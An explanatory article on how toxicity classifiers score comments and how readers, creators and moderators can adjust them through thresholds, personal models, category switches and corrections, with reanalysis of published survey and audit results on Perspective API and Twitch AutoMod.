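# Letting users correct or personalise toxicity classifiers

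## What toxicity classifiers do and where users can intervene

A toxicity classifier scores a text, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely people are to find it abusive, insulting or offensive. News sites, forums and social media platforms use classifiers because people post more comments than moderators can read. Most services act on the scores with one setting for everyone. But people disagree about what counts as abuse, and researchers and some platforms have built tools that let individuals change the outcome. These individuals may be readers who filter what they see themselves, or creators or volunteer moderators who filter a channel that other people read.

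### From comment to score to action

Suppose someone comments under a news article about a city budget, "This is the dumbest plan the council has ever had, and you fell for it." The site's software sends the text to a classifier, which returns a score, such as 0.74. To act on the score, the site also needs a threshold and an action to take on comments that score above it.

Early versions of Coral, a commenting system for news publishers, had a default threshold of 0.8, so the budget comment would have appeared normally. If a comment scored 0.85, Coral warned the commenter that the text might be toxic and let them edit it. If the new wording scored below the threshold, Coral published it. Otherwise, the comment waited in a queue until a moderator, who could see the score, accepted or rejected it.

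Coral got its scores from Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit runs as a web service. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, found several other uses of the same classifier. The comment service Disqus showed moderators a tag. The newspaper *El País* alerted people before they sent a comment. Tune, a browser plug-in from Jigsaw, hid comments only for the person who had installed it.

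The harm from a classifier's error depends on the action it triggers. A mistaken warning takes a few seconds of the commenter's time, but if a comment is wrongly hidden without notice, the reader never learns that there was anything to complain about.

### Counting the mistakes

Take 100 comments and one reader, who would like 10 of them hidden. The filter hides 12.

| | Filter hid it | Filter showed it | Total |
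|---|---|---|---|
| Reader wanted it hidden | 7 | 3 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Reader wanted to see it | 5 (false positives) | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of hidden comments that the reader wanted hidden, here 7 of 12, or 58%. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Plain accuracy would be 92%, only slightly better than the 90% that a filter would reach by hiding nothing.

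Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A filter that hid all 100 comments would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Its F1 would be 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55.

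F1 can also stay almost the same when the filter changes in a way the reader would notice at once. If a higher threshold makes the filter hide only 6 comments, 5 of them rightly, precision rises to 83%, recall falls to 50%, and F1 barely moves, to 0.63. But the reader now loses one comment they wanted instead of five, and sees five they did not want instead of three. Whether that is an improvement depends on which error bothers this reader more.

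The results also depend on whose wishes fill the rows. If a second reader objected to only 4 of the 12 hidden comments and to nothing else on the page, the original filter would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 33% for that reader. For most published figures, researchers compare the toxicity classifier with a label merged from several people's votes, not with one reader's wishes.

### How several raters become one label

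A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. Rieder and Skop report that, for Perspective's main model, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers saw each comment without the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label.

The way raters' votes are merged into one label is easiest to follow in Civil Comments, a public archive of news-site comments with the votes of crowd raters. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, use the common rule that a comment is toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. In this dataset, 66% of comments have exactly four raters, so two such votes are enough. A comment that two of the four raters called toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all four did, and a comment that only one rater called very toxic gets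 the same label as one that no rater called toxic. A vote of "hard to say" counts as non-toxic.

Under this rule, 7.6% of 1.25 million comments are labelled toxic. About three quarters of the rest drew no objection from any rater, either as toxic or under a narrower heading such as insult or threat. At least one rater objected to each comment in the remaining quarter, but the merged label dropped the objection. Such disagreement is common. In the 17,280-person survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments.

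A decent reason to merge raters' labels is that raters make mistakes, and one careless vote should not decide what a classifier learns. But a majority rule also removes considered minority views, and some of the disagreement is not noise. Researchers at Jigsaw found that raters' identity makes a statistically significant difference to how they label identity-related material. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) go further in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, arguing that a score should reflect how far people agree, because toxicity depends partly on the reader and not only on the text.

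To measure how badly the merged label fits one person, Yue and Vance drew one of each comment's raters at random and compared that rater with the majority of the others. The single rater flagged 59.5% of the comments that the majority called toxic and 6.5% of the rest. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43.

At those rates, the majority of the other raters would call about 66 of 1,000 comments toxic. The single rater would flag 100, including only 39 of those 66. Scored as a classifier against that majority, an ordinary rater would have a precision of about 39% and an F1 of about 0.47.

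This does not mean that six in ten of a person's objections are eccentric, because the "majority of the others" is usually three people, who also make mistakes, and a single round of votes cannot separate inattention from a real difference in taste. The finding does help in interpreting benchmark results. Detoxify-unbiased, an open classifier trained partly on these same raters' votes, agrees with the merged label at a kappa of 0.71, so it predicts the crowd's verdict better than a typical rater can. That is good news for readers who share the crowd's verdict, but the 0.71 is not very informative for anyone else.

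### Perspective API and its closure

Much of the research on toxicity, including research on user control, relies on Perspective, a classifier that Jigsaw launched in 2017 and offered for free. The *New York Times*, Vox Media and the comment provider OpenWeb built it into their systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to measure abuse on social media, filter the training data of language models, and grade the models' output.

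Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. The score represents the probability that a reader would see the comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that it does not measure severity. A crude insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that few readers would notice.

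Toxicity scores need care when read as probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, whereas only 7.6% of Civil Comments is toxic, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object. It is safer to treat the scores as a ranking, and users can find a comfortable threshold only by trying several.

The same threshold can also hide different comments after the model is updated. Jigsaw retrained Perspective's models without letting clients stay on an old version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text prompts, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

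Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw accepted access requests only until February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

The main loss for researchers is that nobody will be able to recompute or check a Perspective score. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which preserves a baseline for old comparisons but can't be used to score new comments. They are critical of the substitutes. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages where Perspective covered eighteen. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name. Llama Guard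 and ShieldGemma, two models with downloadable weights, take their definition of harmful content from a written policy, so whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harmful. This is a drawback for scientists who need one fixed instrument, but it is what makes these models attractive to readers who want a filter of their own.

Large language models will probably take over much of this work, but with a general definition of toxicity they do not yet match a single human rater on Civil Comments. Yue and Vance tested seven models, whose kappa with the merged label ranged from 0.10 to 0.33. One cause is that the models mistake direct address for hostility. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more, compared with 6% and 10% for a single rater. The pronoun itself causes some of these false flags. When Yue and Vance changed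 "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies deep in a thread, Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. A service that moved from Perspective to such a model with a general prompt would hide a lot of ordinary argument, since people who argue tend to address each other.

### The four points of intervention

A user can step in at four places between the budget comment and its fate.

The threshold is the simplest place for users to intervene. The comment keeps its score of 0.74, but a reader who sets their threshold at 0.6 no longer sees it, while a reader who sets it at 0.9 does. Setting a threshold takes almost no effort, but it does not change the order in which the classifier ranks comments. Someone who enjoys rude remarks about the council but hates insults to fellow commenters cannot use a threshold to keep the first and hide the second if the classifier gives both kinds similar scores.

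Changing the order requires changing the scores, which means intervening in the model. A personal model is a classifier fitted to one person's judgements. The model for the reader who likes rude politics might give the budget comment 0.3, while someone else's might give it 0.9. To fit one, the reader must first judge a number of examples, or the service must infer their taste from people who resemble them.

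A user can also build a separate filter from labelled examples, rules or written instructions. The oldest form is the list of forbidden words, but *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) notes that people can end up typing in every variant of a word themselves. A written instruction can make finer distinctions, such as hiding insults to other commenters but keeping insults to officials. The budget comment is hard to classify under that instruction because it mocks both the council and the person it replies to in one sentence. People who write filters have to decide cases they did not foresee. A filter built from labelled examples is close to a personal model, and differs mainly in that the user sets out to build it and decides what it is for.

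The fourth place where users can intervene is after the decision. A reader opens the budget comment hidden behind a notice and tells the service that hiding it was wrong. The service may treat this correction as an override, showing that one comment and leaving the classifier unchanged, or it may store the correction and let it influence later decisions.

### Changes for oneself and changes for everyone

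Personal moderation tools, as *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) uses the term, control only what their user sees and do not restrict anyone else's speech. If a reader hides the budget comment, everyone else can still see it. That may help explain the tools' appeal. In a representative survey of 984 US adults by Jhaver and Zhang, cited in *Take the Power Back* (2026), people preferred personal tools to platform moderation for content that breaks social norms. A personal setting can also cover only part of what a user sees, since some people want certain words out of their news feed but not out of their direct messages.

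A creator who lowers the threshold on their own channel also makes a personal choice, but it hides comments from every visitor and deprives the commenters of their audience. When a volunteer moderator's filter wrongly flags comments, it likewise affects members who never chose the setting.

Corrections can have the widest effect of any user intervention. A reader may press the same button to override a classifier or to correct it, but an override affects one comment on one screen, while a correction that feeds into a shared model can change decisions on sites the reader has never visited. Google, for example, let clients suggest better scores to Perspective, its shared model.

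## Setting a personal threshold on a shared score

A user, meaning here a reader who filters only their own view, can easily move a threshold but may not know where to put it. Toxicity scores don't give the probability that a particular user wants a comment hidden. If they did, the best threshold would follow from how much that user minds hiding a comment they want to see compared with showing one they don't. The best-known estimate of what personal thresholds achieve is an 86% rise in accuracy, but much of that rise comes from a weak comparison.

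### The best threshold for a calibrated score

A score is calibrated for a reader if it matches how often they object. Of the comments that score 0.3, they would want 30% hidden. Let p be such a score, let c_FP be the cost to the reader of losing a comment they wanted, and let c_FN be the cost of seeing one they did not want. Hiding a comment is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and showing it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected costs are:

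hide: (1 − p) × c_FP

show: p × c_FN

Hiding is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) takes this rule from the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to measure annoyance itself. If a reader would give up to N good comments to avoid one abusive comment, their threshold is 1 / (N + 1).

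A reader who minds seeing abuse four times as much as losing a good comment should have a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. A reader with the opposite priorities should have a threshold of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If a comment has a probability of abuse of p = 0.3, the filter should hide it from the first reader, because hiding it has an expected loss of 0.7 and showing it 1.2. It should show the comment to the second reader, for whom hiding it has an expected loss of 2.8 and showing it 0.3. A service that uses a threshold of 0.8 for everyone in effect assumes that all its readers have the second reader's priorities.

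How much a mistake matters to a user can also differ from comment to comment. Someone may hate to miss a reply from a friend but not care about missing a stranger's remark. The formula then gives each comment its own threshold, which a single slider cannot do.

The rule also forces a choice on every comment, even when its score is close to the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises cost-based rules for this and lets the system abstain instead. The nearest equivalent for a reader is a notice that covers a borderline comment until they click on it.

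### When the score is not a probability

The formula requires the probability that one particular reader objects. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) reports that Perspective's documentation explained its scores as the share of readers who would object. Even an exact share would not give the probability for one reader. A person who rarely takes offence might object to only one in ten of the comments that score 0.8.

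Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, had five crowd workers judge each of about 3,460 comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and compared the majority verdict with Perspective's score. The scores were too high across the whole range. For example, the majority judged fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 to be toxic. The gap varied by platform, and a YouTube comment that scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score. A reader who wants equal strictness everywhere may therefore need a different threshold on each site.

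*To do or not to do* (2021) notes that setting a threshold by how bad each kind of error is requires calibrated probabilities, not just a ranking. Without them, a reader can't work out which number on the slider reflects how much they mind each kind of error.

The size of the problem is visible in the data of *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the 2021 survey paper by Deepak Kumar and colleagues. They report Perspective's accuracy in each tenth of the score range, counting a comment as toxic if the median of its five ratings was at least "moderately toxic". The accuracy figures imply these shares:

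| Perspective score | Share of comments that raters found toxic |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 19% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 51% |

If readers objected to the same share of comments at each score, a reader whose formula gives 0.2 should set the slider close to 0.6, because roughly one comment in five is toxic there. A reader whose formula gives 0.8 should hide only a few comments at the very top, because even in the top band only about half the comments are toxic.

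The usual fix is to use labelled examples to fit a curve that turns scores into probabilities. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never means a lower probability. A platform that serves readers with many different cost ratios needs the whole curve. But as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains, someone with one fixed ratio only needs to know which score corresponds to it, because the ranking determines how to treat every case above and below that score.

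In practice, the reader can skip the formula and label some comments instead. The software tries each possible threshold on those comments, adds up the mistakes weighted by how much the reader minds each kind, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. For a reader who minds seeing abuse four times as much as having a harmless comment hidden, the threshold is right when they would want to hide about one in five of the comments that score right at it.

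A threshold found this way works only until the classifier changes. Wu and Resnick noticed that many comments received much lower Perspective scores after May 2022. A reader who hadn't adjusted their slider would have started to see comments that the filter used to hide.

### The survey of 17,280 people

Kumar and colleagues ran the largest test of personal thresholds on a shared score. They recruited 17,280 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. Participants saw 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, without the surrounding conversation. They rated each comment's toxicity on a five-point scale and gave reasons if they found it at all toxic. They also said whether they would want to see this type of comment and whether it should be allowed online.

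Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. That makes about 538,000 ratings, an average of 31 per participant, so some people must have completed the exercise more than once. Even so, most participants can't have rated more than a few dozen comments.

The comments differed greatly from an ordinary feed, where most would be harmless. The team scored candidates with Perspective and drew a fixed share from each tenth of the score range, taking more from the bands where raters in a pilot had disagreed most. A fifth of the final set scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and only 15% scored below 0.3.

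Participants disagreed about 85% of comments, but that rate is for disputed material, and it counts even one "slightly toxic" rating alongside four "not at all toxic" ratings as disagreement. Strong disagreement was much rarer. Only 7.5% of comments had a variance of 3.0 or more, out of a possible 4.8.

Participants also distinguished between finding a comment toxic and wanting it removed. They said they would not want to see 37% of the comments rated "slightly toxic" or higher. Two people can therefore agree on how toxic a comment is and still need different thresholds.

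For the threshold analysis, Kumar and colleagues turned each rating into a yes-or-no label for whether the participant wanted to see the comment. They tried every Perspective threshold on all the ratings together and picked the one with the highest F1, then did the same for each participant separately. They assigned a threshold of 1.0 to participants who had not wanted to remove any comments.

| | One common threshold | Personal thresholds |
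|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.18–0.49 | 0.61 (median) |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.60 (average) |
| Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.68 (average) |

The "86%" in the paper's abstract is a relative increase. Accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.68, or by 31 percentage points. With a personal threshold, 71.5% of participants had an accuracy above 0.37. For 21.6%, the best threshold was 0, which hides everything.

Thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. Setting one for each age group gave the largest gain, raising accuracy by 20.6%, to 0.44. Grouping by religion raised accuracy by 10.8%, and grouping by gender raised it by 7.5%. Grouping by political attitude or LGBTQ+ status did not improve accuracy, and grouping by race lowered it slightly.

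These gains were small even though identity affected the ratings. The odds that a participant called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for others, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. But ratings still varied a lot within each group, so a platform that guessed a reader's threshold from their age or religion would often guess wrong.

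### Testing the 86%

The common threshold had an accuracy of 0.37, worse than tossing a coin, because the team chose it to maximise F1 and then judged it on accuracy.

Comments that the filter correctly shows do not count towards F1, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of rightly hidden comments, FP the number wrongly hidden, and FN the number of unwanted comments that got through. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for a calibrated score, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that F1. This threshold can therefore never exceed 0.5, however much a reader minds each kind of error. They also proved that if the score carries no information, hiding every comment gives the highest F1.

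The second result changes how to interpret the 21.6%. A participant might object to 4 of 20 comments for reasons unrelated to the comments' Perspective scores. Hiding all 20 would give an F1 of 0.33 and hiding none would give 0, so F1 favours hiding everything even though this participant wanted to read 80% of the comments. Some people with a threshold of 0 may have disliked nearly everything, but others probably had tastes that Perspective could not predict.

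A more useful baseline is no filter at all. Kumar and colleagues do not report its accuracy, but their other figures allow an estimate. Let h be the share of comments that the common threshold hides. At a precision of 0.35, 35% of the hidden comments were rightly hidden and 65% wrongly. Switching the filter off turns the first group into mistakes and the second into correct decisions, so accuracy rises by 0.65h − 0.35h:

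accuracy when hiding nothing = 0.37 + 0.30 × h

The sampling plan gives a rough estimate of h. About 66% of the comments scored above 0.49, and about 91% scored above 0.18. Hiding nothing would therefore have given an accuracy between 0.57 and 0.64, give or take about 0.01 for rounding.

It is more plausible that the threshold hid 91% of the comments than 66%. If it hid 66%, then 43% of all comments were unwanted, compared with 35% of the hidden ones, so the filter did worse than hiding comments at random. That is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation of 0.39 between Perspective's scores and the toxicity ratings. If it hid 91%, the two shares are 36% and 35%, a difference that rounding could explain.

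Against this baseline, personal thresholds improved accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 6% to 20% in relative terms. Most of the advertised gain came from replacing a setting that hid nearly everything.

Even the smaller gain may be an overestimate, because Kumar and colleagues appear to have chosen each personal threshold and measured its accuracy on the same few ratings. Suppose a participant objects to one comment in 20, again for reasons unrelated to the score. The threshold with the best F1 then sits just below that comment's score, whatever that score is. The average F1 is 0.26 on the 20 ratings used to choose the threshold, but only about 0.09 on new comments. Accuracy falls less, from about 0.53 to 0.48, but a drop of that size would cancel the lower end of the estimated gain.

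Participants who rejected no comments also raise the average accuracy. Their threshold of 1.0 gives them perfect accuracy, the same as they would get with no filter.

The team also chose the personal thresholds for F1, which worked against them because thresholds chosen for accuracy, the measure that the paper reports, would have scored higher. This probably explains why accuracy stayed at or below 0.37 for 28.5% of participants. Anyone can reach at least 0.5 on their own ratings by hiding everything or hiding nothing, whichever is more accurate for them, so these participants' thresholds were poor by that measure. The data support the claim that one threshold tuned for F1 serves many people badly. But because some errors favour personal thresholds and others count against them, the data do not show how much a well-chosen personal threshold would improve on a sensible common one.

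The paper labels a rating positive if the participant "did want to see the comment online". This is probably a slip for "did not", since people who removed nothing received a threshold that hides nothing. The paper also does not make clear how it treated a third answer, "It depends on the context".

A rough calculation suggests that the analysis counted this answer as a wish to hide the comment. About 47% of comments had a median rating of at least "slightly toxic", and participants rejected 37% of those, or 17% of all comments. The accuracy figures imply that at least 36% of all comments were counted as unwanted. Rejections of comments rated "not at all toxic" could hardly account for such a large difference. If conditional answers do account for it, the thresholds were fitted partly to people's uncertainty.

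### Looking for a better test

A fair test would set each person's threshold using some of their ratings and evaluate it on the rest. It would use the same measure throughout, ideally one that reflects how bad that person considers each kind of error, and compare the result both with a common threshold tuned for that measure and with no filter. It would also need more ratings per person. With 20 ratings, an accuracy of 0.68 for one person has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a large improvement could be luck.

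Researchers have reused the survey's data, mostly to fit models. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts individual ratings from people's survey answers and demographic details. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) also uses each person's rating history. Both change the score for each person, so neither shows the effect of moving a threshold on a shared score.

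*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) compares personalised filtering with a universal rule on individual ratings of hate speech. The personalised filter hides a comment when its score exceeds the user's own threshold. But several AI agents produce that score, and the system weights them by the user's sensitivity profile, so any advantage could come from the weights as easily as from the threshold.

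*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test on held-out ratings, with 15 prediction methods run on 46 datasets of individual judgements about text. The paper did not test thresholds, but one of its baselines predicted the average of other people's ratings for each text, which is a shared score because everyone gets the same prediction. On some datasets, this baseline beat every personalised model. The methods as a whole made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others. A shared score can therefore be hard to beat on average and still predict poorly for the readers who have the most reason to want a personal setting.

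A held-out test of personal thresholds on one shared toxicity score still seems to be missing.

### Why a threshold cannot reorder comments

A personal threshold changes the cutoff but not the classifier's ranking of comments, so a more tolerant reader sees every comment that a stricter reader sees, plus any that score between their two thresholds. Personal thresholds therefore suit readers who differ in strictness but agree on which comments are worse than others.

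Changing the threshold can't help when the classifier scores a harmless comment above a toxic one, as Perspective did with two comments from the survey. It gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every rater found it not at all toxic. It gave 0.48 to a tweet in capital letters that called the recipient, their boss and the rest of the Republican Party clowns. Participants' average rating for the tweet was 0.75 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

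A reader may want to see the compliment but not the insult. The table gives the total penalty for mistakes on these two comments, first if the reader minds seeing abuse four times as much as losing a good comment, then if the reverse is true.

| Threshold | Compliment (0.83) | Insult (0.48) | Cost if seeing abuse is 4 times worse | Cost if losing a comment is 4 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
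| Below 0.48 | Hidden | Hidden | 1 | 4 |
| 0.48 to 0.83 | Hidden | Shown | 5 | 5 |
| Above 0.83 | Shown | Shown | 4 | 1 |

No threshold classifies both comments correctly, and those in the middle range misclassify both. That range includes Coral's old default of 0.8 and the 0.75 that Kumar and colleagues used to evaluate Perspective.

Kumar and colleagues examined the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective had most overrated, relative to participants' ratings, and the 100 it had most underrated. Of the overrated comments, 82% contained profanity that participants did not mind. Of the underrated ones, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, and another 17% were political. These were the most extreme cases, so the percentages don't measure how common such errors are. Still, they show that the slider works badly for a reader who is relaxed about swearing but does not tolerate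 bigotry, because raising the threshold to keep friendly swearing also lets in more bigotry.

Some errors have nothing to do with taste. Perspective scored "nofuckingbody" at 0.21 but the same words with spaces between them at 0.93, and no reader's preferences would depend on the spacing.

Separate thresholds for separate kinds of abuse can partly solve this problem. Perspective also returned scores for insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks, so a reader could allow nearly all profanity and still hide most insults. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) offers some evidence that people would use such settings differently. Using a dataset of people's ratings of language model replies, it averages the toxicity of the replies each person saw, giving more weight to the ones they disliked. The resulting profiles varied widely across people and categories, though people can dislike a reply for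 reasons unrelated to toxicity.

Readers have to adjust each extra slider separately. The moderation company Unitary warns in *How to select thresholds* that its scores are uncalibrated, so 0.7 in one category does not mean the same as 0.7 in another. The categories are also less clear to readers than their names suggest. When all five participants in the survey agreed that a comment was toxic, they chose identical categories in only 0.4% of cases. A reader who turns down "insults" may have in mind different comments from those the classifier learned to count as insults. Within each category, the ranking of comments is still the same for everyone.

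*Recourse for reclamation* (2024), a proposal for conversations with language models, adds a small step to a personal threshold. The platform sets an upper limit that no user can change, and users can choose to see text that scores between the default threshold and that limit. In the added step, the system asks users about particular terms, such as slurs that a community has reclaimed, and leaves any term a user finds acceptable out of later scoring. This changes the score of every text containing the term, so a text that used to rank above an insult can now rank below it.

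## Sliders, category switches and label subscriptions on platforms

Platforms usually offer a dial, a few named levels or a switch for each category, rather than letting users type in a threshold. The company decides which scores each setting covers. Sometimes the setting one person chooses changes what someone else sees.

| Control | Choices | Who sets it | Whose view changes | What it cannot switch off |
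|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune | A dial | Reader | That reader's | Removals by the site itself |
| Twitch AutoMod | Five levels per category | Streamer or channel moderators | Everyone in the channel's chat | Twitch's own pre-filter |
| Twitch chat filter | On or off per category | Viewer | That viewer's | The pre-filter and the channel's AutoMod |
| YouTube comment settings | None, Basic, Strict, Hold all | Creator | Everyone who reads the comments | YouTube's site-wide rules |
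| Bluesky labels | Show, warn or hide per label | Reader | That reader's | Takedowns and country-specific blocks |

### From a dial to a threshold

Tune, an experimental Chrome extension that Jigsaw released in 2019, came closest to a simple score threshold. Readers turned a dial to set a cutoff, and Tune hid any comment with a higher Perspective score on sites such as YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The dial ranged from showing every comment to hiding them all. Tune cannot work without Perspective, which supplies its scores.

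With YouTube's levels, a creator knows much less about the cutoff. The None setting works like a threshold of 1, and Hold all works like a threshold of 0. Basic and Strict are in between, but YouTube's *Learn about comment settings* gives no scores and explains only that Strict holds more comments than Basic. The same level may hold more or fewer comments over time as YouTube changes its systems. A creator can only try the levels and check which comments are held.

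Basic also holds suspected spam, self-promotion and gibberish together with comments that may be inappropriate, so no level lets a creator hold advertising but publish rude jokes.

### Settings that a creator makes for an audience

YouTube keeps held comments for up to 60 days in YouTube Studio, the creator's dashboard. Nobody else can see them unless the creator approves them, and viewers have no setting to reveal them. If the creator never checks the queue, a comment held by mistake is effectively deleted.

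YouTube creators can choose a different moderation level for each video. They can also approve users, whose comments then skip the filters for links, blocked words and inappropriate content. This comes close to setting a separate threshold for each commenter. Blocked words apply to the whole channel, and YouTube also holds comments that closely match them. A change of level affects only new comments, so a creator who switches to Strict during a pile-on still has to deal with earlier comments by hand.

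Twitch, a live video platform, offers more detailed controls of the same kind. Its AutoMod tool checks chat messages as viewers send them, and the streamer or the channel's moderators set how strict it is. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) describes categories for sexual content, hostility, profanity, and discrimination and slurs. The discrimination and slurs category has separate filters for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender. The levels run from no filtering through "less", "some" and "more" to "maximum". A streamer can therefore allow swearing and still filter slurs.

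When AutoMod flags a message, the message goes to a queue where moderators see the category and the suspicious words and decide whether to publish it. YouTube and Twitch can both use moderators' actions on queued messages to adjust later decisions.

Twitch viewers have their own chat filter, with one switch per broad category. It can hide more messages but can't show those held in the channel's queue, because they have not reached the chat. Shukla and colleagues tested it on 200 messages, including 100 that AutoMod had let through at its maximum level, and the viewer's filter let all 100 through too. It therefore probably adds nothing in a channel that already uses the maximum setting.

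Some messages in their tests reached neither the chat nor the queue, and streamers have no setting that lets them through. Most of these messages contained slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removes such messages across the whole service before they reach AutoMod.

### The audit of AutoMod

Shukla and colleagues tested how much hate Twitch's AutoMod catches at its strictest settings. They opened test channels that only the research team could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded what appeared in the chat, and a third recorded what AutoMod flagged and why. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they sent about 300,000 messages using over 107,000 comments from four datasets. Twitch repeatedly banned the bots, and the team used 30 accounts.

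At the maximum level, with all the discrimination filters on, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about minorities | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets with coded or indirect hate | 6% | 3% |
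| All four | | 22% | 16% |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of datasets. Judging by their sizes, DynaHate supplied about three quarters of the hateful messages that AutoMod caught, and without it the overall rate would be about 9%. Neither overall rate measures how much hate gets past AutoMod in real Twitch chats, which may contain more crude slurs and fewer carefully worded insinuations than these datasets. The 19% for SBIC is perhaps the most informative figure, because those are real posts that every annotator had called offensive.

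AutoMod seems to react mainly to particular words. The team took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and that contained no slurs, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then blocked all 110. A language model found no swear words in 89.8% of the messages AutoMod had missed.

The same tendency produces false positives. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense if the intent is clear. To test whether AutoMod allows such uses, the researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write sentences that used them in educational, supportive or harmless ways. One sentence wished that all LGBTQ people could live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at the middle setting, "some", and 98.5% at the maximum. The paper's abstract gives 89.5% as the upper limit, although that is the figure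 for the middle setting.

The team chose these phrases because they were sensitive, and most chat contains nothing like them, so the rates don't mean that AutoMod blocks nine in ten friendly messages overall. The result matters most for channels where people discuss their own identity or illness, since they use such words often. Streamers on these channels can set AutoMod to allow a phrase, but then it also lets through hateful messages that contain it.

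The audit covered only English, and the bots sent messages one by one, not as a conversation. When the team mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35 as before. This is weak evidence that AutoMod ignores context, because unrelated messages would give even an attentive human moderator little reason to judge a message differently.

### Why a stricter level does not help much

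The obvious response to a filter that misses most hate is to turn it up. Shukla and colleagues ran the Implicit Hate Corpus through all five levels:

| Level | Hateful messages caught, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No filter | 2 |
| Less | 53 |
| Some | 63 |
| More | 64 |
| Maximum | 64 |

The pre-filter blocked the 2 messages in the first row. After that, nearly all the benefit comes from switching AutoMod on at all. Going from "some" to "maximum" caught about one more hateful message per 1,000, but in the test with friendly sentences it blocked 90 more per 1,000. The two tests used different texts, so these numbers don't show how many friendly messages a streamer would lose for each extra hateful one caught, but a streamer would hardly want to make that change.

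Twitch does not publish AutoMod's scores, but if the levels are thresholds on a score, this is the pattern to expect when the score carries little information about these messages.

Suppose a chat has 1,000 messages, of which 50 are hateful. Ten of these contain slurs and get the highest scores. The other 40 are hateful without slurs, and their scores are spread over the same range as those of the 950 harmless messages. A high threshold catches the ten slurs and nothing else, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. To catch half of the other 40, the streamer has to lower the threshold until the filter also hides half of the harmless messages:

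recall = (10 + 20) / 50 = 60%

precision = 30 / (30 + 475) = 6%

For messages without slurs, the filter does no better than chance at telling toxic messages from harmless ones. Moving the slider changes how many messages are filtered but doesn't make the filter any better at telling them apart.

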